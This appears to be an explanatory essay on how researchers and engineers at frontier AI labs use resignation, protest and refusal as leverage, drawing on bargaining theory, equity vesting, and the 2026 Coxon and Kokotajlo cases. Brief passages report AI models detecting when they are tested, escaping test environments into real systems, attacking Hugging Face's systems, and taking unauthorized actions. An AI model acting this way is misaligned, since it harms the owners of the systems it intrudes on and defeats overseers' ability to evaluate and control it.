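# The bargaining power of technical staff at frontier AI labs

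## Who the technical staff are and what they can withhold

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. All of them depend on researchers and engineers with scarce skills, many of whom have firm views about how governments and companies should use what they build. Their bargaining power, or leverage, is their ability to change an employer's decision by making that decision worse for the employer. They can protest, refuse work or leave. People disagree about whether any of this changes what the labs do.

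In the spring of 2026, OpenAI reworded a contract with the Pentagon (the US Department of War, called the Department of Defense until September 2025) within days of a protest. That same spring, Google signed a Pentagon contract over the objections of its staff, hundreds of whom signed an open letter, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Both companies hire from the same small pool of specialists, so scarcity alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

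### Who counts, and how many there are

Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, train, test and secure the models. Some design experiments and training methods. Some keep huge numbers of chips working together during a training run, or test new models for dangerous abilities. Others try to keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the finished model. The term excludes sales, legal, policy and finance staff.

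Public headcounts cover all employees, so they give only an upper limit on the number of technical staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The figures for OpenAI are older. In March, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000, with many of the new hires going into sales and product development as well as research. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI* (2026), last updated in July, still gave roughly 4,500. If hiring has gone to plan since then, the number is now well above that.

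Technical staff at the other three labs are harder to count because each lab is part of a much larger company. Fortune (2026) reported in May that around 1,000 people have ties to DeepMind's London office. DeepMind also has staff elsewhere. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Meta's AI researchers are a small part of a workforce that mostly runs social networks and sells advertising.

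Far fewer people lead the training of models, though nobody outside the labs can give an exact number. Palazzolo's chart names just over 30 people with power at OpenAI, less than 1% of the workforce. The chart is a rough guide at best, because it covers power of every kind and rank is a poor measure of technical importance. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spends most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers whose scarcity drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Leverage within the technical staff is therefore very uneven. A lab might hardly notice losing one competent engineer among thousands, but its next model could be set back if someone who knows why the last training run failed were to leave.

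### What staff can withhold

The narrowest thing an employee can withhold is labour on one project. Workers who want a union at DeepMind's London offices are asking for a right of moral refusal, which would let employees decline certain projects on grounds of conscience, and for an independent ethics body (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, Communication Workers Union, a British trade union). Without a right to refuse, a manager can give the work to somebody else or treat the refusal as misconduct. General-purpose models weaken this form of pressure further, because a researcher who improves one improves it for every customer, including the military, and cannot withhold that work from a single buyer. Refusal has the most effect where a contract needs its own engineering, such as adapting a model to run on a classified network, and few people can do it.

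Resignation withholds all of an employee's labour. The lab must find a replacement, wait while the newcomer learns the work, and accept that some knowledge has gone for good, perhaps to a competitor. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives a crude sign of the sums involved. It put Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier and just below the chipmaker Nvidia's $7.2 million. This average doesn't show how much a lab would lose from one departure, since customers go on paying for a finished model after some of the people who trained it have left. It does mean that a lab can afford to pay a great deal to keep the people it considers hard to replace. An employee can resign only once, whereas a strike stops work for a time and can be repeated. But a strike takes organisation, and Google told Fortune in May 2026 that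 it had no recognised union at DeepMind or anywhere else in its UK business.

Labs also rely on their employees' silence. Technical staff know about safety tests that went badly, arguments over contracts, and promises the company has quietly dropped. An employee who tells the public, a regulator or a journalist can hurt the lab with customers and politicians in a way that an internal complaint would not. Labs still tolerate a surprising amount of public talk, and Curi describes largely freewheeling policies that let researchers argue about the industry on X. But labs tolerate the sharing of opinions more than the sharing of documents. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

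Finally, technical staff can withhold their goodwill in recruiting. Specialists in a small field know one another, and a candidate with several offers will ask a friend at the lab what it is like to work there. A lab that is growing fast needs those answers to be good. Anthropic grew by about 4,360 people in the 21 months to September 2026, or about 200 a month after departures, and OpenAI's plan for the year called for even faster growth. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to retain top researchers. That is one investor's opinion, and damage to recruiting is hard to measure because labs have no record of candidates who never apply. Fast growth also helps the employer, because a company that hires hundreds of people a month can cover an ordinary resignation without much trouble.

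### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, petitioning or organising, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit, since a customer who switches brands sends a signal through the market, while political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman studied how the two interact.

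One episode at Anthropic involved both exit and voice. The researcher Jacob Coxon chose exit, resigning in 2026 and publicly attacking the company's safety practices. Several colleagues then used voice by endorsing Coxon's concerns while keeping their jobs, as Curi reports. Refusing a single project falls between exit and voice, because the employee stays with the company but gives up part of the work.

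Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice. The Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. Hirschman's explanation was that the customers who cared most about good service had moved to the lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained the loudest. The same could happen at a lab. If the employees who worry most about military work or safety resign first, those who remain will on average be more content with the company's decisions, and the next protest will be smaller. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, slows this by keeping unhappy members inside for longer than their immediate interest would suggest.

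### How the labs pay their staff

Pay is one reason technical staff find it harder to leave than their many job offers suggest. They normally receive a cash salary and an equity grant, which promises them either shares in the company or options to buy shares later at a fixed price. OpenAI's British arm employed 110 people on average in 2025 at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). At Anthropic, EconoTimes reported, stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 was $1.9 billion higher than a year before and cash pay was $510 million higher, so equity made up nearly four fifths of the combined increase.

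Employees earn their grant of shares in instalments, a process known as vesting, and anyone who leaves early loses the part that has not yet vested. Many schedules begin with a cliff, an initial period during which anyone who leaves forfeits the whole grant. Four-year vesting with a one-year cliff is common at American technology companies. Under that schedule, an employee with a grant of 4,800 shares who resigns after eleven months gets nothing. After twelve months 1,200 shares vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. Someone who resigns at the end of the second year keeps 2,400 shares and loses the other 2,400.

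The terms vary between labs and between people, and Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of the most sought-after researchers. Anthropic had hired so quickly that at least four in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Any of them on an ordinary four-year schedule would still have had more than half of their first grant to lose by leaving.

Staff at a private company cannot sell their vested shares on a stock exchange. Private labs instead hold tender offers, which are organised sales in which staff may sell vested shares to investors. In February 2026 Anthropic launched one for current and former employees, which Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimated at $5 billion to $6 billion. The company decides when such a sale takes place and who may take part, which gives it some leverage even over people whose shares have vested. A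 stock market listing reduces that leverage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, going public could let Anthropic's employees sell equity they had earned. Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years, and SpaceX joined them on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

### Who makes the decisions

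Executives decide which contracts a lab signs, what it trains and whom it fires. A board of directors appoints and can remove the chief executive. Investors provide the money and in most companies elect the board, though founders often keep shares with extra votes, as they do at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet.

Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees have their own class of share, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the employees acting together can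 overrule the trust. That is more formal power than technical staff usually have, but they can use it only when the founders agree with them, so it gives them no veto over a contract that the founders favour.

DeepMind's employees are further from the people who make decisions about it. In August, Pichai and Hassabis announced a reorganisation in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads Google's AI work from California and that Demis Hassabis, previously DeepMind's chief executive, has moved to a strategic role as chairman. The London employees who want a union are therefore trying to influence executives on another continent, in a group that earns most of its money from other businesses.

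### When staff deserve the credit

Employees can rarely outvote anyone, so their influence has to be judged by what executives do. Because executives respond to many pressures at once, staff count as having changed a decision only if it changed after they acted, in the direction they asked for, and other pressures don't explain the change equally well.

Timing is the easiest part to check, but it proves little by itself. Direction is harder, because a company can announce a concession that leaves the disputed practice in place. Only comparing the old terms, the new terms and the demand will show whether the practice changed. Most claims are weakened by rival explanations. For example, employees told Curi that they had helped bring about OpenAI's shift towards supporting some state AI laws. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI's policy positions follow from how fast its technology is advancing,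 and people close to the companies said that executives had adapted to a political backlash. These accounts could all be true, and each source had a reason to prefer their own.

A test this strict will miss some real influence. An executive who expects a revolt may drop a plan while only a few people know about it, leaving no public decision to compare with a later one. Staff may also slow a project or win a promise that matters only years later. But under a looser test, staff would get credit for every reversal that followed a petition, including those that a court, a customer or a rival had already forced.

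## When a threat to leave can change a decision

Suppose that a lab has signed a contract and some of its researchers say they will resign unless it changes the terms. The executives will give way if they expect refusing to cost the lab more than agreeing. As an inequality, the lab gives way when

q·n·c + r > B − b

Here n is the number of people who threaten to leave, and q is the chance that each of them leaves because the lab refuses. The lab's loss from replacing each person is c, which covers hiring, delay and lost knowledge. Other losses from refusing, such as a worse reputation, fewer good applicants and lost customers, are included in r. On the right-hand side, B is the original decision's value to the lab and b is the revised decision's value, so B − b is what the lab gives up by agreeing.

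For example, 20 researchers might threaten to leave over a contract worth $1 billion to their lab. Each would cost $50 million to replace, and the executives think each has a one in five chance of leaving, so q = 0.2. The expected cost of the departures is 0.2 × 20 × $50 million = $200 million. This example sets r at zero. If the researchers want new wording that rules out one use of the model, and the contract would still be worth $950 million, then B − b is $50 million and the lab should agree, as it should whenever q is above 0.05. If they want the lab to cancel the contract, b is zero and B − b is the whole $1 billion. Even if all 20 were certain to leave, the cost would only equal the lab's loss from giving up the contract. The researchers would need more people to join them, or a public outcry large enough to make r significant.

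The same threat can therefore be enough to get a rewording but not a cancellation. This only partly helps staff, because the changes a company can make most easily may be the ones that alter its conduct least.

An academic boycott in 2018 fits the pattern. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how 50 researchers pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. Losing foreign collaborators would have hurt the university a good deal, while the statement was easy to make if it had no plans to build weapons anyway.

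The inequality leaves out a good deal. Executives can only guess at q, and staff have a reason to overstate it. Unvested equity lowers q by making resignation expensive. The terms also affect one another. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that a major departure can spur further defections, so q may rise once the first few people go. A lab that gives way once may face another demand a month later, which makes the revised decision worth less to it than the contract alone would suggest.

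### Outside options

How likely people are to leave depends on what they could get elsewhere. The standard theory of bargaining starts with Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, which lists negotiation between an employer and a union among its applications. Nash assumed two rational and equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences, and measured what each would gain compared with no agreement. He proved that the only outcome meeting a few conditions for a reasonable bargain is the one that maximises the product of the two gains. When only money is at stake, both sides make the same profit from the deal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, reached the same outcome with a more realistic model, in which the two sides trade offers and settle because they dislike delay or fear that talks will collapse.

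Suppose that a researcher and a lab can create $10 million a year together, and that neither earns anything while they disagree. They split the money, $5 million each. Now a rival lab offers the researcher $4 million. On the analysis of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, an outside offer makes no difference unless the person would take it. The researcher would not leave a job paying $5 million for one paying $4 million, so the lab can ignore the offer. If the rival offers $6 million, the lab has to match it and the researcher gets $6 million. The conventional approach, which they called naive, treats the $4 million offer as the researcher's starting point and splits only the remaining $6 million, which would give the researcher $7 million. The results of their experiment fit their prediction better than the conventional one.

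The same reasoning applies to a protest over a contract. A rival's offer gives a researcher more leverage only if the researcher would rather take the new job than stay while the contract remains in force. An executive who is sure that the protesters like their work too much to leave can ignore their outside offers, however generous.

### What a departure does to the people who stay

A lab bargains with many employees, and each departure changes the bargaining position of the rest. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, studied a firm in which neither side can commit to future wages or employment, so anyone may reopen a deal. In the game as Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018) describe it in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, the firm bargains with its workers one at a time. If talks with a worker break down, that worker leaves for good,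 all earlier agreements lapse, and the firm starts again with the remaining workers. Each worker's pay therefore depends on how the firm would fare without that person, including the raises it would then have to give everyone else.

Suppose one researcher alone would bring a lab $10 million, two would bring it $16 million, and neither has another job available. In Stole and Zwiebel's stable outcome, the lab and each worker gain equally from reaching a deal. A lone researcher would therefore earn $5 million, leaving the lab $5 million. If the lab employs two and pays each w million dollars, it keeps 16 − 2w. Losing one would leave it with 5, so its gain from keeping that person is 16 − 2w − 5. Setting this equal to w gives each researcher about $3.7 million. If one resigns, the other's pay rises to $5 million, because the lab would have no researcher left if that person also quit.

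The effect reverses if the two researchers need each other. Suppose the pair still bring in $16 million, but one alone would bring in only $4 million. Each earns about $4.7 million while both stay, and if one leaves, the other's pay drops to $2 million. The departure cuts the lab's profit by about $4.7 million, compared with $3.7 million in the earlier case. Both situations probably exist inside a frontier lab. Engineers with similar skills each become more valuable as their number shrinks, while someone who designed half of an experiment may achieve little without the colleague who designed the other half.

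Brügemann and colleagues also found a mistake in the original work. In the game as Stole and Zwiebel described it, workers who bargain early do better than those who bargain late, because a raise for an early worker reduces what the firm pays the later ones. The correction doesn't change the stable outcome, in which everyone gets their Shapley value, the average of what a participant adds across all the orders in which the participants could join. Wolinsky (2000), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non‐binding Employment Contracts*, modelled a firm that can replace its workers and found that even without a union, individual workers have some power over their terms.

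### The talent market in 2025 and 2026

The $50 million in the example is modest compared with what labs now pay for a few researchers. Meta reportedly offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and even billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Meta and Google have offered large grants on accelerated vesting schedules, which let some researchers turn shares into cash within months. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team at Shazeer's start-up, Character.ai. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Shazeer still left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days after that move was announced, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic.

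Newer companies have found it even harder to keep people. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of the founding team, and reports of at least two more departures followed within days. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in the summer that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

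These figures show that rivals will pay enormous sums for certain individuals, and that those individuals can find another job within days. But they don't fit directly into the inequality. A pay package is a poor measure of c, because a lab that loses a researcher also stops paying that researcher. The $2 billion bought several people, so it is not the price of Shazeer alone. And the people in the headlines are a tiny part of the technical staff.

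Their reasons for moving are harder to establish. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the Thinking Machines departures had more to do with money than anything else. Access to computing power may also have mattered, since start-ups struggle to get enough chips. Axios also lists influence over what a lab builds, freedom to pursue a technical idea, and whether the leadership will use its power responsibly. High pay does not keep everyone, though, as several of Meta's expensive recruits left quickly. This much movement makes a threat to quit believable, but it also makes a resignation on principle easier to overlook, because an executive who loses people to better offers every month may not notice when someone leaves over a contract.

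### From pay to policy

A lab can raise one researcher's pay without changing anyone else's, but it can't change a military contract for only some of its staff. Paying researchers to stay can therefore be cheaper than changing the contract. In the illustrative case, suppose a bonus of $3 million each, or $60 million in total, would cut each researcher's chance of leaving from 0.2 to 0.05. The expected loss would fall to $50 million, bringing the total cost to $110 million. Rewording the contract for $50 million would still be cheaper, but if the researchers demanded a cancellation, the lab would do far better to pay the bonuses and keep the contract. Some researchers can't be persuaded to stay with money, so their threats carry more weight.

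A rival's offer is also worth less to a protester if the rival has the same policy. A researcher who objects to military work gains little by moving between Google and OpenAI, since both have contracts with the Pentagon. Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that if all large technology companies do the same objectionable work, protests at each are unlikely to stop it. Abdalla proposes that dissenters build a competitor that refuses the work, to take business from the offending company.

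Anthropic is the obvious example of dissenters founding a competitor. Senior researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety left together and founded the company between December 2020 and February 2021. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) credits Anthropic with a serious safety research programme but also finds that the company intensified competition in the industry. The founders could now set their own lab's policy but no longer had a say in OpenAI's. But later dissenters at OpenAI had somewhere to go. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, moved to Anthropic, as did others with similar concerns.

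Replacements may not share the objections of the people they replace. In 2020, Belfield wondered whether newcomers would absorb the norms of a community whose members had met at the same small conferences for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that some recruits now come for the money rather than the mission. If a replacement doesn't object to the contract, the lab pays c once and faces fewer protesters the next time.

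Hirschman's argument implies that dissenters who leave also take their votes and signatures with them. In Stole and Zwiebel's model, a resignation may still improve the remaining engineers' bargaining position when they ask for a raise, but it doesn't make them want a different contract.

### Does scarcity give AI workers power?

Belfield argued that it does. The paper reviewed activism between 2013 and 2019 and attributed its successes to a coherent shared culture and to high demand for a limited supply of talent. It used a framework of five influences on bargaining power. Belfield judged that four of them favoured AI workers:

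- Their products needed constant upkeep and mostly served consumers, whose opinion companies feared.
- Skilled staff were hard to replace.
- Demand for talent exceeded supply.
- Workers were fairly committed to acting together.

Bargaining favoured employers, because few workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. But in 2019 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

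Belfield left open whether the supply of AI talent would catch up with demand. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. In an appendix, Belfield went further and treated employees as veto players, meaning that companies and the US government could not expand military AI work without their agreement. That has not held up, since Google signed its 2026 Pentagon contract despite objections from its staff.

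Nedzhvetskaya and Tan put much less weight on scarcity in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024, first posted in 2021). They examined 25 collective actions involving AI between 2010 and 2020, ten of which opposed specific corporate contracts. They argue that workers claim a say because an AI system harms them, because they want control over what they make, or because they understand the system better than their managers do. These are good reasons to listen to staff, but none by itself gives a company something to lose by ignoring them. The case in their list that best supports the scarcity argument is from June 2018, when nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Nine people could matter because the work needed their particular skills.

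Scarcity alone does not seem to be enough, since staff at the biggest companies have won less often as their market value has risen. Belfield cited salaries and stock of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for AI specialists with little or no experience, and millions for the top names. The best offers since then have been roughly a hundred times those top figures. Abdalla searched American newspapers for worker actions at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025 and found 153, with a peak in the late 2010s. Successes had become rarer, which Abdalla attributes partly to retaliation and to contracts written so that protest cannot end them. Newspapers choose what to cover, so some of the decline in reported actions may reflect editors' interests, and the data stop before the disputes of 2026. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, repeats Belfield's point about scarce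 talent but concedes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) better explains who wins. It compares 43 disputes over AI, most of them outside the labs, and finds that what an institution stood to lose and what alternatives it had could matter as much as the visibility of the protest, or more. Britain's government dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers within the year because the harm was plain and it had another way to award grades. Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government survived repeated staff protests, and its terms prevent Google from withdrawing the service. In the inequality, such a clause makes B − b so large that no increase in the price of researchers is likely to outweigh it.

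Pi and colleagues also dispute the inequality's assumption that costs can be added together, so that a big enough scandal makes up for a small number of resignations. They argue that one strength cannot replace another, and that a strong coalition, for example, is no substitute for an enforceable law. They are probably right about cases such as Nimbus, where the company has given up its freedom to choose, but adding up the costs is a reasonable approximation where executives still have that freedom.

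Scarcity also adds little to the bargaining power of people who cannot easily change jobs. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 44 organisers in the American technology industry, who described unstable workplaces that made organising difficult. Their jobs ranged from engineering to gig work, so their experience is a weak guide to that of a researcher with several offers. But the study also points to H-1B visas, which tie foreign employees to their employer and make it harder to change jobs or speak out. A visa can make it harder for a highly paid researcher to leave too, and a lab that knows this will put q lower.

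Activists themselves have doubts about resignation. Abdalla asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to rank 37 possible actions by risk and impact, and five finished. They rated quitting as one of the riskiest kinds of action and put it in the lower half for impact. They thought quitting in open protest was much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. Five opinions are weak evidence, but the inequality supports them on this last point, because a public resignation adds to r as well as imposing c on the lab, while a quiet one imposes only c.

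## Unvested equity and the cost of resigning

Unvested equity can weaken an employee's threat to leave. How much it does so depends on the size of the grant, the date of the resignation and how the share price has changed since the employee joined.

Suppose a researcher joins a lab with a grant worth $4 million, which vests in equal monthly instalments over 48 months after a six-month cliff. The share price soon doubles and stays there, so the grant is worth $8 million. If the researcher resigns after four months, they forfeit all $8 million, including about $0.67 million for work already done. If they resign after twelve months, they keep $2 million and forfeit $6 million. The table breaks down the loss, in millions of dollars, for several resignation dates.

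| Leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits | Pay for past work | Future pay at the original price | Price gain on future pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 8.00 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 6 months | 1.00 | 7.00 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 24 months | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 36 months | 6.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The clearest loss is pay for work already done, which a researcher forfeits only by resigning before the cliff. Someone who stays from month four to month six receives $1 million, compared with about $0.33 million for any two months after that. A new employee with serious doubts about the lab therefore has a strong reason to stay and keep quiet until the cliff has passed.

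Losing future pay is different, because someone who leaves also stops doing the work, and another lab would probably pay for the same labour. The gain in share price is harder to replace, because a rival grants shares at its own current price and the new grant starts with no gain. If the rival matches the original $1 million a year, the researcher who leaves at month four is $4.33 million worse off and the one who leaves at month twelve is $3 million worse off. If the rival matches the grant's current value, the first loses only the $0.67 million and the second loses nothing.

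Unvested equity therefore makes resigning much harder for some staff than for others. A famous researcher can ask a rival lab to replace all the equity they would lose, while an ordinary engineer may get only a standard offer. People who want to leave the industry altogether have no rival lab to ask, and they include those most likely to resign on principle.

Unvested equity gives staff more reason to stay when a lab's value grows quickly. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. By September it was reportedly aiming for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). At that valuation, a $4 million grant from February would be worth about $20 million on paper, before dilution by new shares. A fall in the share price would weaken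 the incentive to stay, because a rival's new grant would soon look better than the unvested part of the old one.

### Shorter cliffs

Competition for staff has shortened the cliff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was abolishing its cliff for new employees, having cut it from twelve months to six earlier that year. The company wanted new staff to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before any equity vested. xAI had also relaxed its rules. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, according to an employee who left before reaching it.

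In the example, abolishing the cliff would let the researcher who leaves at month four keep $0.67 million. The researcher would still lose the other $7.33 million, so the cost of leaving would fall by only about 8%. The change would have more effect on timing, because employees would no longer have a reason to wait for the cliff date. It would also make early dissent a little safer, because new employees know that under a cliff, a manager who dismisses them in month five takes away all the shares they have earned.

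### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at the company for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their stock vested. By leaving, he gave up the whole grant, though he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

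Neither holding has a published value, so outsiders can't tell how close Coxon's loss came to the $8 million in the example. The four months are also disputed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, cites a report that Coxon joined only in July. Either date puts him well short of the vesting cliff.

Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He suggested that a remedy might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

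Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would later force it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that models now routinely detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests harder to trust, and he pointed to recent security incidents. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that models from both labs had broken out of their testing environments that summer and got into real computer systems without permission. The public therefore got a forecast from someone who had worked on the technology, but no evidence of misconduct that a regulator could have acted on.

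Several colleagues backed the warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

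Anthropic responded mildly. When CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to a later post in which Hubinger noted that Anthropic had acknowledged the danger in its published risk report but rated the chance of present models gaining such power as low (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). According to paddo, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

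### Did Anthropic change course?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In it, he argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. The one measure he committed Anthropic to immediately was giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. That is a real change in how the lab works, and the evaluators had started by November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

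The timing is consistent with the claim that Coxon brought this about, but Amodei's position only partly matched Coxon's. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Coxon had also objected to a private company making such decisions by itself. Amodei wanted governments to require the same access at other labs and to help coordinate limits on the pace of progress, which partly meets that objection, but in the meantime Anthropic continued to set its own pace.

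There are also strong rival explanations for Amodei's change of mind. His own two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week before Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its work after similar incidents and would cooperate on an independent review with METR, a group that tests AI models (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). Amodei also gives METR as his example of an embedded evaluator. More than a thousand lab employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI down. paddo notes that several chief executives spoke out in the same news cycle as Amodei's essay, which would have been hard to arrange in four days.

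This evidence is not enough to attribute any decision Anthropic or OpenAI had made by December 2026 to Coxon's resignation. The resignation may have sped up the essay, and it probably made it harder for Amodei to say less. But Anthropic was already moving towards outside review, and it rejected the more drastic step Coxon had raised.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Coxon gave up shares that were not yet his. At OpenAI before May 2024, people who left could lose shares that were.

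Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The company asked him and other departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from ever criticising OpenAI or revealing that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later criticised the company, risked losing all their vested equity. Kelsey Piper described these terms in Vox that May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024).

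Kokotajlo refused. He told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth.

In the example, a researcher who leaves after 24 months normally keeps $4 million and forfeits $4 million. Under terms like OpenAI's, the researcher would also have to agree never to criticize the company to keep the first $4 million. The potential loss is then $8 million at every date in the table, and the vested portion remains at risk after the researcher leaves. An ordinary vesting schedule penalizes only leaving, whereas this agreement also penalized speaking out. Those with the most vested equity to lose had usually been there longest, so their warnings would have been the best informed.

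OpenAI gave way within a week of Piper's article. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so from people who declined to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Four days later Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman and other executives, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. They also showed that OpenAI could shut former employees out of tender offers, which would have left them with shares they could not sell. On 23 May the company began telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his vested equity and was free to criticise the company.

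Former staff deserve a good share of the credit for this change. The company revised its terms right after their accounts and documents became public, and it changed almost exactly what they had objected to. Press coverage added to the pressure, but it depended on a former employee willing to talk and on people willing to pass on documents. The legal risk of enforcing the clause may also have mattered, though that risk had existed for years without leading the company to change its terms.

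OpenAI also gave up little by conceding. It lost the power to silence former employees, which it could hardly have used by then without a scandal, and it kept every contract, product and training run. In the inequality, B − b was small and r was large. Coxon wanted something that could have made Anthropic lose its place in the race, so a much larger public reaction had less effect on what the company did.

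### Why the known cases are individuals

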